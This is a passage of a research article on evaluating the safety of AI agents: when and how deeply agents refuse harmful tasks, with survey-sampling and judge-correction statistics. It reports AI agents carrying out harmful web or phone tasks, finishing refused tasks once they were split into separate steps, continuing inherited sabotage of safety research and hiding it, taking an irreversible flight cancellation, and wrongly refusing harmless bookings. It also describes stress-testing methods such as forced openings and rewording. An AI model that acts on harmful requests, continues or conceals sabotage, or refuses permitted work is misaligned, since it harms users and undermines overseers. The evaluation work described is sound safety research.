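*SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) graded web agents on a scale that fits these states. It gave them 250 harmful tasks, such as posting misinformation on a forum, on working copies of four kinds of website. Each run got one of four levels: immediate refusal, delayed refusal, failed attempt or completion. For two models, members of the research team graded runs on 150 of the tasks by hand, and the pairs of graders almost always agreed.

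| Change of state | What it shows | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started to refused | The instruction alone was enough for a refusal | 18.8% | 0% |
| Not started to under way | The agent took at least one step | 81.2% | 100% |
| Under way to refused | The agent could still stop | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| Under way to harmful completion | Neither caution nor lack of skill prevented the harm | 6.2% | 22.2% |
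| Still under way at the end | The agent neither refused nor succeeded | 29.9% | 77.1% |

Testing only the first response would show a modest difference in refusal rates between these models, 18.8% against 0%. The difference is larger among tasks the models had started, of which Claude refused 56% and Qwen almost none. Both models are old, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the same gap appears with newer agents.

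Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested agents that operate phones. In one test, they showed each agent a harmful instruction and the phone's home screen, and recorded only its first action. In another, the agent worked on a real phone while a person checked every action and blocked the final harmful one.

| Agent | Refused at the first step | Refused at any point on a real phone |
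|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 20% |

The first column covers 1,381 tasks and the second only 50 of them, so the choice of tasks may explain part of each difference. GPT-5.4's difference is hard to explain by chance, since 38 refusals in 50 runs give a 95% interval of about 62% to 87%. Gemini's 14% comes from only seven of 50 runs, with an interval of about 6% to 27%.

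A cheaper test by Sun and colleagues used screenshots recorded while a person did the task. It stopped as soon as the agent's action differed from the recorded one, so it could not detect any later refusal. GPT-5.4 refused 38.2% of 144 tasks in this test, half its rate on a real phone. In survival-analysis terms, the first mismatch censors the time to refusal. This censoring could be informative, because an agent about to refuse might first hesitate or look elsewhere.

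Sun and colleagues defend the cheaper test because its refusal results matched those from the real phone in 89.6% of 250 runs. But two of the five agents never refused in either test, and they account for 100 of the matches. In the other 150 runs, the two tests gave different results 26 times, or 17%.

Refusals come much earlier in some other tests. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models controlling a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one scene, the model is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. Across all models, 27.3% of runs ended in a safe refusal, 37.4% in harm and 35.3% in neither. Most of the safe refusals (88%, or about 24% of all runs) came at the first call to the model, before the arm moved. About half of the runs that did not end in a safe refusal at the first call caused harm.

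The timing of refusals also varies between models in the same test. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks with simulated tools. GPT-5 refused 19.2% of the tasks before starting and 57.1% after starting. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused 72.3% before starting and 2.1% after. Their overall refusal rates were similar, at 76% and 74%, but a test that stopped at the first response would have made GPT-5 look far less safe. No model except GPT-5 and its smaller version refused more than 6% of tasks after starting.

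The timing of refusals can also change with input length. *When Refusals Fail* added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks. Delayed refusals were a small share of all refusals, but the share grew with the padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The paper suggests that long inputs weaken the early detection of harm. However, Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it may have lost track of the task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40% over the same range, while its score on harmless tasks halved. The paper suggests that something other than safety training may have caused refusals like these.

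### Deeper safety or slower recognition?

A late refusal, unlike an immediate one, is evidence that a model can stop after it has begun. If levels are counted in task steps, an agent that refuses after three harmless steps has shown what it does at level 3.

An agent that refuses partway through has still started a task that it perhaps should have declined, and it may already have done some of the harm. Researchers disagree about how to score this. Tur and colleagues count both immediate and delayed refusals as successful. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge instructed that an agent should refuse a harmful task straight away, so a delayed refusal could pass the first evaluation and fail the second. Chang and colleagues count a run as harmful if the harm occurred at any step, even if the agent refused afterwards.

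In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the worst case post-hoc abstention, in which an agent takes an irreversible action and then declines. Their tasks are mostly well-intentioned requests that contain a flaw. In one example, an agent cancels a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradict each other, which leaves the traveller with no flight. To catch such cases, Liu and colleagues check the log of tool calls as well as the final message.

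Ma, Zhu and colleagues measure the harm an agent has done as the share of a task's harmful steps that it carried out. GPT-5 averaged 0.137 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct 0.242. If these averages cover all the harmful tasks, GPT-5 carried out an average of at most 24% of the harmful steps (0.137 / 0.571) in the 57.1% of tasks that it refused late. This limit assumes that all its harmful steps came from those tasks. The true figure is probably lower, because GPT-5 did not refuse about a quarter of the tasks at all. Its late refusals therefore usually came before most of the harm.

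A late refusal is slow only if the harm was visible earlier. The SafeArena tasks state their harmful aim in the instruction, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have refused them at once. In *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the harm becomes visible only partway through. The agent handles an ordinary office request, such as booking a spa session for a client. One page says that the session is in a 40°C hot tub, and another says that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. None of the agents that stopped did so on reading the request. About half stopped at the booking form, where the client's record appears in some versions, so those refusals were prompt given what the agent knew, even though they came late in the run.

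No run in *SEAM* ended on the user's instruction alone, even when the instruction stated the danger. The agents opened the pages first and stopped once the pages confirmed what the user had written. An evaluator should therefore record the steps at which the harm became visible, the agent first acted harmfully, and the agent refused.

Agents can also recognise that a task is harmful and still not refuse it. When Ma, Zhu and colleagues asked their models beforehand whether the tasks might be harmful, the models put the probability above 99%, yet GPT-5 still started 81% of them. In the household test, ten of the 12 models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky when asked, but only two safely refused more than 70% of the time. So in many late refusals, the agent probably recognised the harm some time before it refused.

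*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) suggests that tool results dilute the original request. The models tested, which handle both images and text, almost always refused when they made no tool calls, and refused less often as the number of calls rose. That trend is weak evidence on its own, because a model that refuses at once makes no calls. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals in every model tested. This is better evidence for dilution, although the repetition may also prompt a model to reconsider.

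### Harmless steps in a harmful task

An agent can do part of a harmful task without giving harmful help. Suppose a user asks it to find a company's public address and then send a threat there. The first step is an ordinary search that the agent should do for anyone, so if it does the search but refuses to write the threat, it has not failed. The annotators for Ma, Zhu and colleagues likewise labelled each step separately and did not count a search for public information as harmful, even within a malicious plan.

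The difficulty comes when a harmful task is made up of steps that look innocent. Tur and colleagues took 49 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused and had a person give it the steps separately. The model completed all 49, with an average of 1.26 attempts per task. Some of the steps, such as opening a forum, were harmless, but others, such as posting an abusive message, were harmful. A model that posts an abusive message has failed, regardless of how it was given the earlier steps.

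If every part of a harmful task is harmless on its own and the model never sees the parts together, it has nothing to refuse. An evaluator measuring the danger of a service should still count the combined result as harm, but that result doesn't show that the model's refusals are shallow, because no refusal was overcome. To prevent such harm, the provider would need to look across all the parts, for example by monitoring a user's overall activity.

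### Benign twins

A low rate of harm can mean that a model is careful or that it is bad at the task. A benign twin of the task helps tell these apart. In *SEAM*, the twin of the spa booking changes only the water temperature, from 40°C to 32°C, so the same clicks become safe. The table shows results for four configurations, with the amount of reasoning in brackets.

| Model | Harmful actions | Twins completed | Twins stopped | Twins never finished |
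|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 0.0% | 78.4% | 20.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 0.2% | 41.8% | 23.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (low) | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (high) | 0.2% | 24.2% | 1.1% | 74.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol with high reasoning carried out the harm in only 0.2% of runs, a rate close to those of the two Claude models, but its low rate reflects unfinished work. It finished only a quarter of the harmless twins, and in 93% of the harmful runs it looped until it reached the step limit. Opus 5.5 completed most of its twins, so its 0% mainly reflects caution, although it also stopped one harmless booking in five. The general-purpose models from other developers, such as DeepSeek, completed 92% to nearly 100% of the twins and carried out the harm in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, so lack of skill did not hold down their harm rates.

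*SEAM* treats a run as censored if it ends in a technical failure, unreadable output or an exhausted reasoning budget, and reports these runs separately. Technical failures are probably unrelated to the content of the task. An exhausted reasoning budget might be related to it, since a model may reason longest when the facts on two pages conflict.

SafeArena also pairs each harmful task with a safe one, and Tur and colleagues use the pairs to calculate a safety score. They take only the tasks whose safe version the agent completed and ask how often it also completed the harmful version:

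$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{pairs with both versions completed}}{\text{pairs with the safe version completed}}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0% and Qwen-2-VL 21.5%. Claude therefore completed 45% of the harmful tasks whose safe versions it could do. That is far above its overall completion rate of 6.2% in the hand-graded runs, so the overall rate was low partly because Claude failed at many of the tasks, safe or not. The score covers only tasks the agent is able to do, and a more capable successor would be able to do more of them.

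### A narrower bound

Twins can also narrow the worst-case range for the overall harmful share. In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful prompts, that share was $0.01 + 0.96q$, where $q$ is the harmful share among the 960 refused prompts, so it could be anywhere from 1% to 97%.

Suppose the evaluator now writes a benign twin for each refused prompt, and the model completes 40% of these twins. If the harmful versions are no easier than their twins, the model could complete at most 40% of them as well, so $q \le 0.4$ and

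$$0.01 \le P(Y=1) \le 0.01 + 0.96 \times 0.4 = 0.394$$

The upper limit falls from 97% to about 39%. The lower limit stays at 1%, because a twin shows only that a model could do something, not that it would. If the agent completes 40% of the refused runs' twins within the same five steps, this adjustment also lowers the upper limit for the 200 agent runs with competing events from 81% to 36%.

If the threshold for failing the evaluation is a harmful share above 50%, the model would pass under the narrower range, whereas the original range left the result undecided. At a threshold of 25%, the result would still be undecided.

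The upper limit depends on the assumption that the harmful tasks are, on average, at least as hard as their twins. A few can be easier if others are harder. This assumption is easy to accept for the spa booking, where the steps are identical, but harder to accept elsewhere, because deleting a database takes less skill than repairing one. If the model would complete the harmful versions five percentage points more often than the twins, the upper limit would be 44%.

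Models that seldom refuse attempt both versions of a task, so their results can help show whether the harmful and safe versions are similarly difficult. Llama-3.2-90B refused 11.4% of the harmful SafeArena tasks and Qwen-2-VL refused 0.7%. Tur and colleagues found fairly small differences between these models' completion rates on harmful and safe tasks. This suggests that the paired tasks are similar in difficulty, though the harmful versions could still be slightly easier.

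A model may also refuse a twin by mistake, as Opus 5.5 apparently did with many of the harmless bookings. Such a refusal isn't evidence that the model can't do the task. Suppose the model completes 40% of the twins, refuses 20%, and tries and fails at the other 40%. It might have been able to do the 20% it refused, so the safe assumption is $q \le 0.6$. The upper limit then rises to about 59%, and the model no longer passes at the 50% threshold.

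Sampling adds further uncertainty. If the evaluator wrote twins for only 100 randomly chosen refused prompts and the model completed 40, the 95% interval for the completion rate would reach about 50%, and the upper bound would be about 49%. The bound also covers only what the model could do under the test conditions. A user who gives it better tools or more attempts may get it to do more.

### Handing over a half-finished run

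To learn what a model does once harm is under way, an evaluator can supply the beginning of the harmful task. The UK AI Security Institute did this in a 2026 study (Kirk et al.) that tested four Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.7, for sabotage of safety research.

In the first part, the agents worked through whole tasks in 297 scenarios without any prompting towards sabotage. People reviewed the runs that an automatic judge had flagged and found no sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, but in the institute's earlier study by Souly and colleagues, frequent refusals left much less work to check for some models. If a model did all 297 tasks and the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on its sabotage rate in such scenarios would be about 1%. That limit may not carry over to real use, because all four models could reliably tell the scenarios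 from real use when asked.

For the second part, another model wrote realistic runs in which an agent reasons about sabotage and begins to carry it out. The researchers cut these runs off at various points and gave them to the tested models as if they were the models' own history. A model could then report and correct the earlier misconduct or actively continue it.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
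|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. In 65% of the cases where it continued and the earlier history contained reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning contradicted the work it presented. The rate was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute does not know why.

These rates depend on the set-up as well as the model. The study reported low prefill awareness, but a model that noticed the inserted history might behave differently. Instructions can matter even more. In *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026), 17 models read a log of three harmful decisions and then chose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options, in 100 scenarios. Under neutral instructions, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe action, while Gemini 3.1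 Pro Preview did so 76% of the time. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the rates for the first four models to between 91% and 98%. The sentence had little effect when the log contained only safe decisions.

Rodríguez Salgado also kept the extra sentence and varied the number of harmful decisions in the log, which in effect measures safety depth in task steps. Gemini's unsafe rate went from 4% with no harmful decisions to 100% with one. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one and 98% with two. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% with one and reached 76% with two. Without the extra sentence, GPT-5.5 made no unsafe choices even after three, so its depth under neutral instructions is right-censored at three steps, assuming a shorter harmful history would not have been more dangerous. These depths may not apply to real tasks, because choosing from a list is much simpler than carrying out sabotage.

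A continuation rate is weak evidence of how often a model would start sabotage. The institute regards its unprompted test as the most direct evidence on that question, and says that a half-finished run puts a model in a situation it may never meet. It still considers the continuation test useful, because one model could inherit another's work and should then correct any misconduct in it. Models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in situations the unprompted test does not cover, but the institute says this relationship is unclear and is still studying it. The institute also does not treat the absence of unprompted sabotage as proof that the models would never undermine safety research.

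Multiplying the results of the two tests could greatly underestimate how often Mythos Preview would start sabotage and carry it through. If it starts sabotage in at most 1% of runs and continues it in 7%, the product is at most 0.07%. But the 7% comes from sabotage that another model began. If Mythos Preview ever began sabotage itself, whatever led it to start would probably also make it more likely to continue, so the true share could be much closer to 1%.

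## How can the designs be combined and checked?

Getting past a refusal takes more resources than sending a plain request, so an evaluator with thousands of refusals may not be able to stress-test them all. The evaluator can instead send every prompt plainly once, then stress-test only a random sample of the refused prompts. Survey researchers have used the same plan since the 1940s to follow up with people who don't return questionnaires.

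### Following up a sample of refusals

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published the method in 1946, and *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004) reprints part of their paper. Postal questionnaires are cheap, but many people ignore them, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Interviewers get answers from nearly everyone but cost far more. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed posting questionnaires to the whole sample, then sending interviewers to a random selection of the people who hadn't replied. Each person interviewed represents several non-respondents.

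This follow-up is still needed when a survey gets many replies. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a postal survey in two states that received about 53,000 replies, but the response rates were only 27% and 39%. The researchers then drew a random sample of 1,300 non-respondents and got answers from more than 90% of them by using payments and a shorter questionnaire. Those answers gave better evidence about the non-respondents than the 53,000 replies could.

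People who answer late can also differ from those who answer early. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes a large American survey that still had 2,171 unresolved cases after about ten weeks. The survey's staff pursued only a random half of these cases for another ten weeks and counted each resulting interview twice. The late respondents were more likely than the early ones to have high incomes and college degrees, and to live in large cities.

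The same calculation works for refusals. In the running example, a model refused 960 of 1,000 prompts and gave harmful completions to 10. Suppose the evaluator picks 100 of the refused prompts at random and forces a particular 25-token opening on each, and 30 end in harmful completions. Each followed-up prompt represents 9.6 refusals, so the estimated harmful share is

$$0.01 + 0.96 \times \frac{30}{100} = 0.298$$

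or about 30%. A standard 95% interval for 30 out of 100 runs from about 22% to 40%, which makes the range for all the prompts about 22% to 39%. Without the follow-up, the worst-case range was 1% to 97%. Following up 400 refusals and finding the same 30% would narrow the range to about 26% to 34%.

This 30% is the share of prompts that would end in harm if someone forced that opening after every refusal. It does not apply to other openings or to rewordings.

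The evaluator should count a second refusal during the follow-up as no harm at that stress level. But if a provider's filter blocks a run before the input reaches the model, nobody knows what the model would have done. If that happened to 10 of the 100 runs, the range would widen by nearly 10 percentage points.

The evaluator also must not choose which refusals to follow up. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018) note in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* that survey staff may pursue "quick wins" (reluctant people who seem similar to those who have already answered). An evaluator who followed up only the most hesitant refusals would make a similar mistake and probably overestimate the harm.

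The evaluator can still oversample some kinds of prompt, provided they weight the results to correct for it. Suppose 860 of the refused prompts are about everyday crime and 100 are about biological weapons. A simple random sample of 100 would include only about 10 on weapons, so the evaluator might draw 50 from each group instead. Each sampled crime prompt then represents 17.2 refusals, and each sampled weapons prompt represents 2. If 20 of the crime prompts and 5 of the weapons prompts turn harmful, the overall estimate is about 37%, compared with 25% if the evaluator ignores the weights.

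### Assigning the stress at random

To compare kinds of stress, the evaluator can draw a larger sample and divide it randomly into groups, with one setting per group. For example, the evaluator could split 600 refused prompts into six groups of 100. Two groups would get forced openings of 10 or 50 tokens, two would get 10 or 100 further attempts, and two would get five or ten rewordings. Agent tasks need their own sample of partial runs, cut off at different steps.

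A computer should assign prompts to groups at random before anyone sees a stressed reply. The groups then differ only by chance in the prompts they contain, so a large difference in results must come from the stress. A small difference may still be due to chance. With 100 prompts in each group, the 10-point difference between harmful shares of 30% and 20% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

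The evaluator should report each group separately. If forced openings produce harm on 60% of prompts and repeated attempts on 4%, the average of 32% is not the harm rate for any test the evaluator ran or any attacker they expect.

To check whether the tests agree about individual prompts, the evaluator has to run the same prompts through more than one test. The evaluator can choose another 100 refused prompts at random and apply every kind of stress to each, using a fresh conversation for each test. This prevents one test from affecting the model's answers in the next, as a first interview might affect a person's answers in a second.

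However, the provider may keep a record. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending harmful queries for judgment often led to account suspensions. A suspension cuts off every test that has not yet run. If the evaluator runs the tests in random order, the missing ones are less likely to be concentrated in one topic or kind of stress.

### Do the tests measure one depth?

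If a single property of the model's training made its refusals robust, those that withstood one kind of stress would tend to withstand the others. The evaluator can check this by ranking the 100 shared prompts by depth on each scale and comparing the rankings.

Censoring leaves some of the order unknown. If prompt A fails after 10 forced tokens and prompt B survives 50, the longest opening tested, B is deeper on that scale even though its exact depth is unknown. If both survive 50, nobody knows which is deeper, so that pair provides no evidence about agreement. A measure called Goodman and Kruskal's gamma uses only the pairs that both scales can order:

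$$\gamma = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs in opposite orders}}$$

If 300 pairs are in the same order on both scales and 100 are in opposite orders, gamma is 0.5. It would be 1 if the scales agreed perfectly and about 0 if they were unrelated.

Low agreement may just mean that the tests are noisy. If two runs of the same test correlate at 0.6, two different tests that are equally noisy should also correlate at only about 0.6, even if they measure the same thing. The evaluator needs to run each test twice to find the highest correlation to expect between them.

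High agreement between the scales can also be misleading. A model that cannot write working malware will survive every test on malware prompts, so those prompts will score as deep on every scale. Restricting the comparison to prompts whose benign twins the model can complete removes much of this effect.

A stricter test is to predict the results of a kind of stress that wasn't used to make the predictions. Suppose 30 of the 100 shared prompts fail under rewording. Someone who knew only this overall rate would give every prompt a 30% chance of failing, for a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.21. Now suppose a model fitted to the results of forced openings and repeated attempts on other prompts gives 40 of the prompts a 60% chance of failing and the other 60 a 10% chance. If 24 of the first group and 6 of the second fail, its score is 0.15. That improvement would be evidence that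 failures under the different kinds of stress have something in common, particularly if the prompts' topics alone could not produce it.

The evaluator can also check whether $p = e \times h$, where $p$ is the chance of harm in one plain attempt, $e$ is the chance that the model leaves its refusal, and $h$ is the chance of harm once it has. The evaluator has to estimate $h$ from forced openings, because an estimate from the plain attempts would make the equation true by arithmetic.

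Suppose that for one prompt the model leaves its refusal in 2% of attempts ($e$), and forcing openings the model would have written itself gives an $h$ of 40%. The predicted $p$ is then 0.8%, or about 80 harmful completions in 10,000 plain attempts. Counts between about 60 and 100 would be consistent with this prediction, and uncertainty in $e$ and $h$ widens that range somewhat. A count of 20 would suggest that the forced openings were unrepresentative, that the model detected the inserted text, or that the judge scored the two kinds of reply differently.

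If the tests fail these checks, their results can still be useful, but the model has several depths, which the evaluator should report separately. There is some reason to expect this, since the four small models that Kapoor and colleagues tested ranked differently under repetition than under rewording.

### Checking against a known order

An evaluator can also try the tests on models whose ranking is already known. Qi and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused nearly all plain requests but only shallowly. They trained a second version on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The results below are the shares of HEx-PHI requests that ended in a harmful answer.

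| Test | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text added to the request by an automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Every test ranked the two models correctly, which a plain test could hardly have done. The forced-opening results are the least impressive, because the training also used openings of up to 100 tokens. The other two tests were unlike the training but still detected the difference.

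But the size of the difference varied greatly. Training cut the harm from a five-token opening by a factor of 15, while it only halved the harm from added text. Zhang and colleagues also report that models trained this way remain vulnerable to attacks that change the prompt. The tests seem to measure something in common, but a model's result on one would be a poor estimate of its result on another.

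### Refusals with known answers behind them

It is hard to check whether a stressed answer shows a model's full ability, because few people can grade instructions for a weapon and nobody should test them. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. The questions were 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and some competition mathematics problems.

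They produced the refusals in three ways. They used a system prompt to tell some models not to answer questions on the subject, and fine-tuned others on examples of refusal. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, so that its own safety training caused the refusals. As a control, they rewrote the same problems with unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those the model could solve in that form. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems under the system prompt, and Haiku refused 92.8% of its rewritten problems.

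The researchers then tried eight ways of getting past the refusals and measured how much accuracy each one cost, a loss they call the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A_{\text{before}}$ is the model's accuracy without the added refusals, and $A_{\text{after}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of the grade-school problems. Under one attack, in which another model rewrote the context of each request, the tax was 91%, so Llama got only about 8% of its answers right. The largest tax in the study was 92%. For Haiku, two attacks got past more than 99% of the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

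The models were still able to solve the problems they refused, since a counter-instruction in the system prompt restored the answers with no loss of accuracy, and fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy only slightly. Attacks with similar success rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so an evaluator cannot infer the loss from how often an attack works. Larger models did not lose less accuracy, and the loss was not consistently greater on harder problems.

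The measure has its own selection problem, because it compares accuracy on the questions the model answers under attack with accuracy on all the questions before the attack. This hardly matters when an attack gets past nearly every refusal. But one method that appeared to preserve accuracy got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biosecurity questions, and those may have been easier than the rest.

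A poor answer under stress is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. It can also make safety depth look greater than it is, because a reply too muddled to be useful does not count as a harmful completion. Suppose a rewording produces harm on 15% of refused prompts and also halves the model's success rate on their benign twins. If it halves success on harmful requests too, the model complied with about 30% of the refused prompts.

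Forced openings were not among the eight methods, so their tax is unknown. An evaluator who uses them should measure it, for example by forcing similar openings on benign twins. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers could give researchers versions of their models without safety training to provide a baseline for real harmful tasks.

### Correcting for the judge

Stress can also produce wrong answers that a judge scores as real help. Topol checked the judge for the ten-attempt survival study on 749 cases that people had labelled. The judge agreed with the human label in 76.5% of cases and disagreed in 17.1%. It rated the other 6.4% as low-risk, which Topol counted as inconclusive. The 17.1% combines missed harm with false alarms, so evaluators cannot use it to correct a harm rate.

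A correction needs two separate figures. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity, $c$, is the share of harmless replies that it clears. If $\theta$ is the true harmful share, the measured share $m$ is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

$$m = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for $\theta$, which gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

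$$\theta = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

If a judge with a specificity of 96% flags 4% of replies as harmful, the estimated true rate is zero, because the judge would wrongly flag 4% of replies from a model that never did any harm. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 80%, the same 4% would mean an estimated true rate of 3.8%. Specificity therefore matters a lot when the measured harm rate is low, and less when it is high. For example, if a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 30 of 100 stressed replies, the corrected rate is 29%.

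The formula works badly with a weak judge. If sensitivity is 20% and specificity is 90%, the denominator is only 0.1, so a one-point error in the measured rate changes the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and adds that using error rates from one model's replies to correct another's assumes the judge makes the same errors on both. Error rates measured under one kind of stress may also not hold under another, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic.

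Some judges miss many harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges on 596 replies labelled by people. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, while the three general chat models caught 6% to 65%. Putting a refusal sentence in front of unchanged harmful text reversed the chat models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. A judge could therefore mistake a reply that opens by declining and then helps anyway for an immediate refusal. People should read a random sample of the replies labelled "refused" as well as those labelled "harmful".

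A measured harm rate of zero is weak evidence of safety if the judge misses most harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, argues that without human labels such a result puts no upper limit on the true rate. Suppose human labels show that a judge catches 20% of harm, and the judge flags none of 100 replies. Its underlying flag rate could still be as high as 3%, so the true harm rate could be as high as 15%.

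Adding more judges is a less reliable remedy than it seems, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* proves that without some outside check on accuracy, even unlimited agreement among judges leaves the true rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. All the judges might be responding to something unrelated to harm. If labelled data show that a judge's sensitivity is at least $a$ and its specificity is at least $b$, then

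$$\frac{m+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{m}{a}$$

with limits below 0% or above 100% cut off there. With several judges, the true rate has to lie in all of their ranges. This holds however strongly their errors are related.

The paper applies these bounds to 1,000 responses, of which experts had labelled 65% as toxic. Three model judges missed 20.5%, 33.8% and 65.5% of the toxic ones. All three missed 14.2% of them, compared with the roughly 4.5% expected if their errors had been independent. The bounds put the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Both limits came from the best judge, GPT-4, so the other two did not narrow the range. Keeping only the number of votes for each response widened the range to between 34.8% and 73.1%.

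Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 90% on the 100 followed-up refusals, and people have checked the 40 answers from the plain test. Allowing for judge error as well as sampling error then widens the overall range from 22–39% to about 14–49%. But 100 replies are few enough for people to read in full, and doing so is probably the best use of their time, since each reply represents 9.6 prompts.

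### What a report must state

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret a result like this.

| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Scale | Forced tokens, from 0 to 25 |
| Intervention | One stated 25-token opening, forced on 100 randomly chosen refused prompts |
| Refusal rate | 96% of 1,000 plain requests |
| Censored share | 70 of the 100 followed-up prompts gave no harm at 25 tokens; the other 860 refusals are censored at 0 |
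| Range | 22% to 39% from sampling alone; 14% to 49% with judge error |
| Assumptions | The judge's minimum sensitivity and specificity hold for these replies |

Treating the 70 prompts as censored at 25 tokens also assumes that no shorter opening would have produced harm. The estimated harmful share does not depend on this assumption.

The description of the intervention should state the number of attempts and define success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks turned a 32-point lead for one into a 50-point deficit. In the same study, translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a model that judged how specific and convincing the replies were. For one of the tested models, 31 of the 50 replies the researchers reviewed merely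 translated the request back into English.

Evaluators should also keep every reply and each judge's label for it. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* had only the vote totals for a larger set of 28,194 responses, so it could narrow the toxic share only to between 55.4% and 100%.
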